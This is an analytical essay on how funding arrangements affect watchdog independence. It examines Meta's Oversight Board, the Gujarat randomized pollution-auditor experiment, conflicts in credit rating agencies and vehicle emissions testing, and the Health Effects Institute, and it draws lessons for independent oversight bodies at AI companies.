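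Meta plans to test user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries, and its Oversight Board has warned about ending fact-checks outside the United States. If notes replace paid checks there, as they did in the United States, some partners will lose most of their income. Until Meta decides, those partners have a reason to avoid provoking it. Full Fact published a critical report about the program in 2020, but an organization that gets three quarters of its revenue from Meta would take a much bigger risk by publishing one.

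## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which paid fact-checkers to examine its users' posts, also pays for the Oversight Board, a group of academics, lawyers and other experts who review the company's decisions about which posts to remove. Dawn's *Facebook board admits ‘frustrations’ in oversight work* (2025) reports that Meta announced the board in 2018, when the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and false stories about elections had badly damaged public trust in the company. Meta is the board's only significant funder, so the board's funding scores 1 on the Herfindahl index. But Meta also put legal barriers between its money and the board's rulings, which makes the board a good test of how well such barriers prevent mission drift.

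### The trust, the company and the members

In October 2019 Meta set up a trust in Delaware to hold the board's money. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in, and the trustees can spend it only on running and overseeing the board. The trust owns a company, Oversight Board LLC, which employs the staff. According to Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019), the trust also reviews the annual budget and formally appoints and removes the board's members.

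Trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. Facebook described that rule in *Capturing Feedback* (2019), which explains how the company changed its plan after a public consultation. The Oversight Board's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that members have no contract with Meta and that Meta can't remove them.

Meta has more say over who joins the board than over who is removed. The Oversight Board's *Board Member Privacy Notice* (2024) acknowledged that Meta had "an active role" in screening and selecting members. Meta can't punish a member for a ruling, but it could help keep out a candidate who seemed likely to make unwelcome ones, and no rule about removal can prevent that. Meta also has a say over the board's powers. Under Facebook's *LLC Agreement* (2019), changing the board's charter required the consent of the company, a majority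 of the trustees, and a majority of the board. This stopped Meta from rewriting the charter alone, but it also let Meta veto any expansion of the board's powers that required a charter change.

Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the board, and Meta can also refer cases. The board chooses which cases to hear. If it rules that a post should stay up, come down or carry a warning screen, Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. The board's other work is advisory. It recommends changes to Meta's rules, and Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but can decline the recommendations. It also writes longer policy opinions at Meta's request. For example, if the board finds that Meta wrongly deleted a satirical cartoon, Meta has to restore the cartoon but can keep the rule that led to its deletion.

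### How long the money lasts

Meta has announced four contributions to the trust:

| Announced | Sum | Intended to last |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | – |
| July 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | $30 million | Through 2027 |
| May 2026 | $13 million | Through 2028 |

The first two sums come from the Oversight Board's announcement of the 2022 funding, which Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) described as a three-year commitment. The 2024 figure is less certain. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* calls it a $30 million contribution, while Reuters reported in May 2026 that Meta had committed at least $30 million a year for three years. Both could be right if the trust already held most of the money for those years.

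These figures suggest a steep decline in funding. The 2022 commitment works out to $50 million a year, the 2024 one to about $30 million a year by Reuters' account, and the latest payment adds $13 million for one more year. The trust may also have savings, so $13 million isn't necessarily the budget for 2028. Other reports are consistent with the decline. In April 2024 the board told some employees their jobs were at risk, according to Recruiting News Network's *Meta's oversight body prepares to lay off workers* (2024). The annual report mentions "targeted budget cuts" in the same year, when appeals to the board rose by a third.

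In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told board members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Its sources said Meta had already cut funding significantly that year and had signaled more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and that staff expected another round of layoffs. The $13 million followed eight weeks later. Paolo Carozza, one of the board's co-chairs, announced it without giving the sum and thanked Meta for its "leadership" (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). The payment covers a period Meta had apparently always planned to fund, so it doesn't settle whether funding will continue in 2029.

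Nothing in these reports suggests that Meta was punishing the board for its rulings. Platformer pointed to Meta's need to save money for AI infrastructure, and Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026) noted that Meta had spent the past year dismantling much of the rest of its moderation system. Like the MacArthur Foundation, Meta may have lost interest. The board would also have more warning than most grantees get, because its money will last two years beyond the end of 2026.

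Those two years still matter for independence because a trust can protect the money it holds but not the next payment, so the protection weakens as the money runs down. The board recently added its co-chairs to the body of managers that runs its LLC. The annual report presents this as a way to handle strategy, budget and operations together, but the people who lead the board's work on Meta's decisions now share responsibility for a budget that depends on Meta.

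### Rulings and recommendations

The board often finds against Meta. Of its 65 decisions in 2024, 31 (48 percent) were summary decisions, which it issues when Meta reverses its decision on a post after the board has selected the case. Meta also lost some of the other cases. More recent results are mixed. The board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists a 2026 ruling that overturned Meta's decision on an AI-generated sexualized video, but the board upheld Meta's decision on a news report that showed passport details.

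A high overturn rate is only weak evidence of independence. The board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, or about 8,600 for each decision it issued, and it has good reason to choose cases in which Meta probably made a mistake. Being overturned also has little effect on Meta, which only has to restore or remove some posts.

Recommendations could cost Meta more, since they can apply to billions of users. By August 2025 the board had made 317 of them, and it sorted them by what Meta had done:

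| Status | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined | 46 | 15% |
| Omitted or reframed | 26 | 8% |

In its headline figure, the board describes 74 percent of its recommendations as "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does." (The first four rows of the table add up to 77 percent, and the whole table is two recommendations short of 317.) Yoshino and Lemos, two board members, later wrote that Meta had adopted roughly 75 percent "either whole or in part." If they were using the same measure, their figure is too high, because published information confirms full or partial implementation for only 34 percent. Still, the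 number of recommendations with confirmed implementation grew from 75 to 107 in about a year, so Meta did not start ignoring the board when it began paying less.

Some of the changes reached many people. Meta began labeling AI-generated images and video. It relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed," loosely "martyr," which had led to more removals than any other single word. It also let first-time offenders avoid a penalty by completing a short lesson, and more than 7 million Facebook users opened the notice about this option in three months. But none of these changes seems likely to have cost Meta much revenue. They show that the board can improve Meta's rules, but not that it could get Meta to give up something profitable.

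### Criticizing Meta in autumn 2026

The board challenged Meta publicly within months of the May payment, even though it depended on Meta for funding. In September the co-chairs responded to Meta's plan to test Community Notes in Latin America by urging it not to treat the notes as a direct replacement for fact-checks. The Oversight Board (2026) pointed out that Meta had told the board the two programs served different purposes, and that notes often rely on fact-checks. It also disclosed that Meta had not yet sent the first report the board had asked for, on how Meta would decide whether a country was too risky for the notes.

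Two election controversies followed. On September 23, shortly before Brazil's election, Meta briefly stopped President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign page from running political ads. According to *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026), Meta said that some of the page's activities broke its rules but did not say which ones. On the same day, Meta took down an Instagram profile that had just published a popular video about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and political scandals. It later reversed both decisions. In the United States, Meta removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, before the midterm elections.

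On October 20 the Oversight Board (2026) criticized Meta for "recurring enforcement failures." The co-chairs wrote that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and that its in-house expert reviewers should have looked at the restrictions on Lula's ad accounts. They also complained that Meta still had no public measure of how well its election safeguards worked, although the board had asked for one after Brazil's 2022 election.

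The board's October statement was blunt, but it did not challenge Meta's account of events. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics suspected suppression. The board called the removal an "enforcement error," which accuses Meta of carelessness rather than bias. That may well be accurate, but Meta had already admitted to errors. Two weeks later, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reported that Meta was going to automate more of its moderation anyway.

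The September statement is better evidence of independence, because it opposed something Meta was doing on purpose. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that Meta wanted the notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts. While Meta was still deciding whether to fund the board after 2028, the co-chairs publicly opposed replacing fact-checks with the notes. This doesn't rule out the board anticipating Meta's wishes elsewhere, such as in its choice of cases, but it is hard to reconcile with a board that avoids annoying its funder.

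The board may also have had a practical reason to be outspoken. Among the options Platformer described, the trust could create a new body to do similar work for other technology companies. A reputation for criticizing Meta would help such a body look credible, so the threat of losing Meta's money could have made the board more candid.

### What Meta controls without touching a ruling

The bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) describe the board's purpose as making independent decisions about "important pieces of content" and giving opinions on Meta's content policies. This description omits how Meta designs its feeds, what it spends on moderators and which products it launches. A ranking system that spread false stories to millions of people might do more harm than any single post, but the board could make binding decisions only about the individual posts.

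Meta also decides which policy questions to ask the board. In May 2022, two months before the $150 million commitment, it withdrew a request for advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, which the board called "disappointing." When Meta did consult the board on Community Notes, it asked how to expand them. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) says the board's opinion would advise on "what factors Meta should consider" in the international rollout and how to weigh them. The co-chairs later defended fact-checks anyway, but in a public statement that Meta was free to ignore.

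Platformer's sources said that by spring 2026 Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. The decline in policy questions would matter more, because the board's opinions on them are its main chance to influence a policy before Meta adopts it. Fewer case referrals would have little effect, since users submitted all but eight of the 2024 appeals.

The board's dependence on Meta for access may constrain it more than its dependence on Meta for money. The board needs Meta's answers to understand why a post disappeared and Meta's data to see whether a recommendation changed anything. Its analysts measured the effect of the "shaheed" change with the Meta Content Library, a research tool that Meta provides. In October the co-chairs wrote that it "remains unclear" why No Kings accounts were not in cross-check, a program that guarantees human review before Meta acts against important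 accounts. With full access, the board would presumably have known why. Carozza's announcement also listed answering the board's questions among the commitments that Meta had "renewed" along with the funding, which suggests that Meta believes it can reconsider its cooperation too.

Meta could weaken the board without pressuring anyone about a ruling. It could ask the board fewer questions, supply data slowly, refuse to widen the board's powers and let the money run out. The trust is irrevocable, but that doesn't prevent any of this. Meta has done milder versions of several of these things, though possibly for reasons unrelated to the board's criticism.

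The main evidence against this view is that the board's scope has grown. It gained the power to require warning screens in 2022, ruled on its first Threads post in 2024, and recently began reviewing decisions to disable whole accounts, which matter far more to users than single posts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the board said one ban raised "serious questions" about due process. In December it took up the ban of an Instagram account that displayed Romanian fascist leaders, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta's own report praised the first of these reviews. A company trying to keep the board harmless would probably not have allowed them, although losing an argument about a few accounts would also do it little harm.

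None of this amounts to mission drift, because the board was set up to review content decisions and still does so, often critically. Its limits were part of the design, and a watchdog can neglect the most important questions without drifting if its purpose excludes them. A change in its choice of cases as 2028 approaches would be more worrying. Since the board publishes which policies its appeals concern and which regions they come from, outsiders could check whether it begins to avoid the subjects most awkward for Meta.

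### Lessons for AI companies

Critics of the board have complained that it is too slow and cautious to change how Meta handles the hardest disputes about speech. The board itself admitted in December 2025 to "frustrations" with its arm's-length role, according to Dawn. Its members nevertheless recommend the model to AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that legislation is necessary but too slow, and that companies should also create independent bodies with power over specific decisions. They want these bodies to have:

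- irrevocable funding, and control over their own membership
- members from around the world with fixed terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- outside standards, such as human rights law, that the company can't change when they become inconvenient
- published decisions with reasons, and a clear line between binding rulings and advice
- a defined remit that can adapt as the company's problems change

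The board meets most of these conditions but falls short of the one about membership, because Meta has a role in screening members. The conditions also don't require the company to keep paying. Yoshino and Lemos say that a company must not be able to control decisions "by clawing back funding." Meta can't do that, but it can decline to renew, which may have much the same effect in the last years of a grant. An AI company could avoid this problem by paying for a longer period in advance or by committing to a funding formula that it can't cancel alone. Their condition about remit doesn't specify who decides when to adapt it. Whoever decides has the same kind of power that AI companies have when they choose what outside assessors may examine.

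In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026), Suzanne Nossel, another member of the board and the principal of Smart Power Strategies, draws on experience at the board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require (Nossel, 2026). The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's earlier, related criticism that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its AI model, Claude, has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognize users' rights. On those two points, Nossel is asking AI companies for something that already exists at Meta, where the Oversight Board hears users' appeals and issues rulings that bind the company.

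All three are insiders recommending their own institution at a time when it may need new clients, so readers should allow for possible bias. But their experience is hard to get any other way, and Yoshino and Lemos ask for some protections that the board itself lacks. They would have had little reason to do that if they only wanted to advertise the board.

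## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant agreed on a fee with its auditor and could hire someone else the following year. In 2009, a group of economists and the state's pollution regulator used a lottery to pick about half the eligible plants in two regions and changed these terms for them, leaving the rest alone. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The lottery rules out selection effects, which none of the evidence on foundations, fact-checkers or NGOs could do, so this is probably the best evidence available on how being paid by the organization under review affects an examiner's findings.

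### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring the dirtier plants to submit an independent audit every year, on top of inspections by the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditor would visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to both the plant and the board.

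The scheme had safeguards. Every audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. An audit firm also had to leave a plant after three years in a row, but the plant chose the replacement.

The low price of audits strongly suggested that the scheme wasn't working. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Plants that stayed under the old system during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board gave the reports only a cursory review because it didn't trust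 them, and industry groups went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board didn't follow up on them.

### Four changes at once

The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
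- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 percent of the readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

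The researchers raised the money for the pool, so these plants neither chose nor paid their auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the colleges re-checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors or passing the results to the board. This gave the researchers two readings for the same chimney or drain, one from an auditor paid by the plant and one from a college with no reason to please it.

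### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors in the control group reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit and that 73 percent were between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found only 19 percent of plants in that range and 59 percent over the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the re-checks would have shown the same cluster. The auditors also failed to report that some plants were very clean, probably because writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring.

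Across all pollutants, the re-checks found 56 percent of the control group's readings within the limit, while the auditors had reported nearly 85 percent. The new rules reduced that gap of 29 percentage points by about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still put 39 percent of particulate readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

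Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at plants assigned to them by the lottery than at plants that had hired them. After adjusting for actual pollution, the difference was in the same direction but less certain. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest firms joining the new scheme. Firms that falsified readings for their own clients could report accurately, and did so more often when their pay no longer depended on the client.

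The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per liter. In the re-checks, plants whose wastewater got no further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per liter, and the limit was 30, so a plant could cut its pollution substantially and still be far above the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

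Honest audits reduced pollution mostly at the dirtiest plants and had little effect on plants that the board was unlikely to punish. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent where it was over ten times the limit.

The pollution result is less certain than the finding on false reporting. A few extremely dirty plants in the control group account for part of it, and capping the highest readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants. In the published article, the fall was mainly in water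 pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What the experiment can't separate

All four changes applied to the same plants, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. This is the study's main limitation for a watchdog deciding which protection to ask its funder for, because the lottery, the pool and the re-checks would be very different requests.

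Pay for accuracy began a year after the other changes, and the timing provides some evidence that it made auditors more careful. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when accuracy began to affect their pay. But the researchers also drew new assignments that year, and the mix of audit firms changed, so the jump may have had other causes. There is also tentative evidence that re-checks improved accuracy. Near the end of the study, audit firms that had recently had a reading re-checked at a control plant became more accurate at control plants, apparently because they realized re-checks could happen there too.

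Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no re-checks could keep the extra money or share it with the plant. Re-checks alone would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would have to skip some of it. This is reasoning rather than measurement, but any one of the changes alone seems unlikely to have been enough.

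A blogger writing as gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors outperform those whom the audited firms select and pay. But few people could have guessed that false reporting would fall by 80 percent, or that the same firms would behave so differently under the two systems. The blogger granted that the trial created momentum for a reform that people inside the board had probably discussed many times. The blogger also pointed out that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small engineering works such as school buildings, which undercuts the researchers' remark that the audited party hired the auditor in every market they knew of.

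### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the changes in 2012, and the High Court allowed them in 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and neither officials nor auditors can influence the match. Gujarat also kept the fixed fees, but the plants pay the auditors again, without outside funding.

The board also postponed the re-checks. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still reviewing the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said that "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable were taken up." Nobody explained why, but a staff shortage is one likely reason. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), which audits public bodies, reported in 2022 that the state had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018 and that many of the remaining posts were vacant.

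The same CAG report is the closest thing to an independent check on the reformed scheme. Its chapter *Other important issues* examined audit reports for 2017 to 2019 on 26 large industrial units, including power stations and refineries. Air readings in the audit reports didn't match those from the board's inspections or from continuous monitors. Auditors had measured noise only during the day, although the limits are different at night. CAG concluded that the scheme's "very purpose" was defeated, mainly because the public couldn't see the audit reports and the reports didn't give the total amount of pollution each plant emitted.

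This doesn't show that random assignment failed. Emissions vary from day to day, so some mismatch is normal, and CAG didn't say whether the auditors' figures were usually lower than the others. Finding out how truthful the auditors are now would require a new round of re-checks.

The audits still matter to people who live near the plants. In the High Court of Gujarat's *Satyajeet Paras Nath Rai Kumar Versus State of Gujarat & Ors* (2026), a resident accused a paper factory of polluting the village of Sarigam. The board replied with its own inspections and with air and noise readings that three outside auditors had taken between 2022 and 2025. The court dismissed the case as frivolous and ordered the resident to pay 100,000 rupees. The auditors may well have been right, since the board's inspectors reached similar conclusions. But it took a site visit for the inspectors to find that the factory's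 continuous emissions monitor was stuck at a single value below the limit. The factory blamed a faulty sensor and had it repaired.

Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered Gujarat's model but changed nothing. The central government has since adopted part of it in the Environment Audit Rules, issued in August 2025. The rules create a profession of registered auditors and provide for assigning them at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility, which is similar to what CAG had found in Gujarat.

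### Bond ratings without re-checks

Jiang and colleagues found that when Standard & Poor's began charging bond issuers in the United States in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. In one respect, this is better evidence of the effect of who pays than the Gujarat experiment, which also assigned auditors at random, fixed their fees and re-checked their work. But an issuer that pays for a rating can also decide not to buy one, so the switch probably also gave issuers some power to choose who rated them.

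In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. The ratings study had no comparable re-checks, so it could not rule out Bonsall's argument that the higher ratings were deserved.

Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the current system, in which bond issuers pay for their own ratings. It argues that this system produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that even in the mortgage markets at the center of the 2008 financial crisis, bonds with better ratings defaulted less often. But the default record shows only that the agencies put the bonds in the right order. If an agency rated every bond two grades too high, the order would still be right, and investors would still be taking more risk than they realized. Gujarat's auditors could in principle have ranked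 plants correctly while understating their pollution, by subtracting a third from every reading.

Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang that offers a closer parallel to the audit firms that worked under both systems. The study compared two teams at one rating agency that judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

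Charging investors instead might not solve the problem. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an investor who wants the higher return also wants the better rating. If this is right, the people who rely on a watchdog's findings can also corrupt those findings if they benefit from a favorable answer.

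A rating agency's owners, as well as its customers, can influence its ratings. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, a working paper by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), examined Moody's after it became a public company in 2000. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5 percent of its shares. Moody's gave more favorable ratings than Standard & Poor's did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and length of the investment, as one would expect if Moody's favored companies its shareholders had invested in. The researchers say the results can't be explained by Moody's having better information, although that is harder to rule out for ratings than for measurements of chimney emissions.

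### Many customers who can go elsewhere

Watchdogs that worry about a dominant funder usually try to find more funders, which doesn't help in cases like vehicle emissions testing. A testing station has many customers, and no single driver's fee matters much to it. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at more than 11,000 stations, or roughly 2,500 tests per station. If each test were for a different customer paying the same fee, the average station would score 0.0004 on the Herfindahl index of concentration, which is very close to zero.

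Stations with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. The higher pass rates could have other causes, such as newer cars in areas with many stations, but the lost customers suggest that mechanics have a reason to be lenient, since drivers who fail can try another station nearby. Limits on price competition may make this worse, because stations that can't lower their fees can still attract drivers with an easier test.

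Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found a sharp drop in the number of vehicle test results just above the legal limit, like the one that re-checks exposed in Gujarat. When a state tightened its standard, more than half of the vehicles that should newly have been at risk of failing passed immediately. So many owners are unlikely to have repaired their vehicles in time.

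Under resource dependence theory, any one driver should have almost no power over the station, and that is true. But all drivers want to pass. Having many funders protects a watchdog when they want different things, because a finding that annoys one may please another or not matter to the rest. It offers little protection when they all want the same result and can leave if they don't get it.

The Gujarat experiment left open how much of the harm comes from choosing the auditor and how much from paying. The vehicle study helps separate the two. Drivers choose and pay the station everywhere in its data, but how easily they can go elsewhere varies. Stations were more lenient where drivers had more choice, which suggests that the power to choose the examiner does harm beyond that caused by paying.

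| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the examiner | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Each plant | The plant | 29 percent of readings falsely within the limit |
| Gujarat, experiment | One central pool | A lottery | About 80 percent less false reporting |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Each plant, at a fixed price | Software, at random | No comparable test |
| Vehicle testing | Each driver | The driver | More passes where there were more competitors |

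An audit team in Gujarat with 15 equal clients would have scored 0.07 on the Herfindahl index, and one that worked only for the central pool would have scored 1. By this measure, the old system would have looked far safer, although its reports were much less truthful. Having a single payer did no visible harm in the experiment because the payer wasn't being audited and wanted accurate numbers.

The researchers who ran the pool had no stake in the factories, but the state government that oversees the board also wants industry to grow. Officials who preferred favorable audit results could lower the fixed fee until it no longer covered the laboratory work, or keep postponing the re-checks, without any plant having to bribe anyone. Random assignment stops plants from choosing their auditors, but someone still has to set the fee, run the lottery and decide whether to check the results. The same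 would be true of a pool for AI auditors.

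## The Health Effects Institute

The auditors in the Gujarat experiment got their fees from a pool whose managers had no stake in the factories. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a research organization in Boston, gets its core funding from two parties with a stake in its findings: the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates exhaust from cars and trucks, and the companies that make the vehicles. If HEI slanted a result to please one funder, the other would have reason to object.

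HEI pays scientists to study the health effects of air pollution and reviews their work. It doesn't inspect anyone, but it does much of what a watchdog over both its sponsors would do, because its studies test whether one sponsor's products make people ill and whether the other's rules are supported by good evidence.

Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, traces HEI to a 1977 requirement in the Clean Air Act that vehicle companies test the health effects of their emissions. Greenbaum, HEI's president when the paper was published, calls the research of that period "dueling, defensive science." The head of EPA and the industry's chief executives agreed that there had to be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980. The legal requirement probably helped, because the companies had to pay for health research anyway and had little use for research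 their regulator didn't believe.

### Who controls what

An HEI vice president told the Senate that EPA and industry funded the institute "jointly and equally" (O'Keefe 2002, *Health Effects of Particulate Matter*). Congress's auditors counted 24 automobile and engine manufacturers on the industry side (GAO 1986, *Air Quality Standards*). If the manufacturers count as one funder, because they want roughly the same thing, HEI's core income scores 0.5 on the Herfindahl index. Splitting industry's half equally among them gives 0.26. By either figure, HEI looks far more exposed to its funders than a vehicle testing station with thousands of customers, although EPA and industry, unlike the station's customers, want different results.

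The sponsors have some influence over HEI's general direction and very little over particular studies:

| Decision | Who makes it | Sponsors' role |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities | HEI, in a plan it renews every five years | They say what they need |
| Board members | – | EPA's head and the core industry sponsors must both agree |
| Members of the research and review committees | The board | None |
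| Choice of studies | The research committee, with the board's final approval | None |
| Review of results | The review committee | None |
| Publication | HEI publishes all results | None |

The Health Effects Institute bars sponsors' current employees from its board and both committees. They can join some advisory groups, but only those with no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies. Scientists who have taken industry or EPA money in the past can still serve. Greenbaum defended this to a House subcommittee in 2012, arguing that a stricter rule would exclude some of the best experts. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Fostering Quality Science at EPA* (2011), which covers two hearings.

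The review committee has no part in the research it judges. At least two statisticians take part in every review, and the reviewers can ask for the underlying data. Researchers may publish in scientific journals, but they must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they ran. If a team tests a pollutant against ten diseases and finds a link with one, a journal article might mention only that one, since journals tend to prefer positive findings. The HEI report must include all ten. HEI publishes the report with the review committee's commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, so a sponsor would need help from many people it doesn't employ to bury a result.

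### The reanalysis of 2000

HEI's hardest test concerned two studies by outside researchers. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 its researchers reported that the risk of early death was 26 percent higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the six cities, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. The American Cancer Society study covered about 552,000 adults in 151 cities and also linked airborne particles to earlier death. In 1997 EPA used these and many other studies to set its first limits on particles smaller than 2.5 microns across. EPA expected the limits to cost $6 billion to $8 billion, while industry spokesmen talked of hundreds of billions.

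Opponents of the limits demanded the raw data. *Scientists Challenge New Disclosure Law* (Cromie, 1999) names the petroleum industry in particular. *Prevailing winds* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2012) adds members of Congress and some governors, and lists carmakers among the industries that spent heavily to discredit the science. An industry-backed group sent protesters in white lab coats to Capitol Hill with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. James Ware, then the school's acting dean, later acknowledged that it also refused because nobody relished having "a hostile group combing through your data."

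In February 1997 EPA gave in to pressure from Congress and urged Harvard to release the data. Harvard proposed an independent review instead, and gave HEI what the school's account calls a warehouse full of data. HEI's reanalysis team could see all of it, the participants' records stayed private, and the sponsors took no direct part. The arrangement depended on Harvard's cooperation, since a reanalysis needs the participation of the original researchers, as the National Research Council's *Alternative Approaches to Data Access* (2002) points out. Harvard had a strong reason to cooperate, because otherwise it would probably have had to give the data to its opponents.

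The work took about two and a half years and cost roughly $1 million. The team first checked the data quality, then repeated the original calculations and got the same results. It then tried other statistical models to see whether something else, such as poverty, climate or a different pollutant, could explain the early deaths. If Steubenville's residents had died younger only because they were poorer, for example, the link with particles should have disappeared once the model accounted for income and education.

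The link largely held up, but the team found that the risk was lower among people with more education, and that sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also associated with deaths. Opponents of the limits could reasonably ask whether the gas had caused some of the harm that researchers had attributed to particles. HEI published these complications along with the main result.

The result favored EPA and disappointed the vehicle makers, at least those that had hoped to overturn the limits. But it probably did them limited harm, because much of the expense would fall on old power plants and coal-burning factories. The oil companies that had pushed hardest for the data were not core sponsors. The reanalysis is weaker evidence of HEI's independence because the industry paying half its core budget did not have the most to lose.

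The review was a serious risk for EPA, though, because the agency had just based an expensive rule on these studies, and a finding that they were wrong would have been humiliating. When HEI took the job, neither sponsor could know which of them the findings would hurt, and both had reasons to want a trustworthy reviewer. By the time the findings arrived, it would have been awkward for either sponsor to attack an institute it had been funding for 20 years.

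In 1998, before HEI's reanalysis was finished, Senator Richard Shelby added a provision to a spending bill that gave the public access to data from federally funded research at nonprofit institutions. According to the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, the White House budget office limited this access to data behind published findings that the government had used in making binding rules. The provision did not cover privately funded research, even when an agency relied on it.

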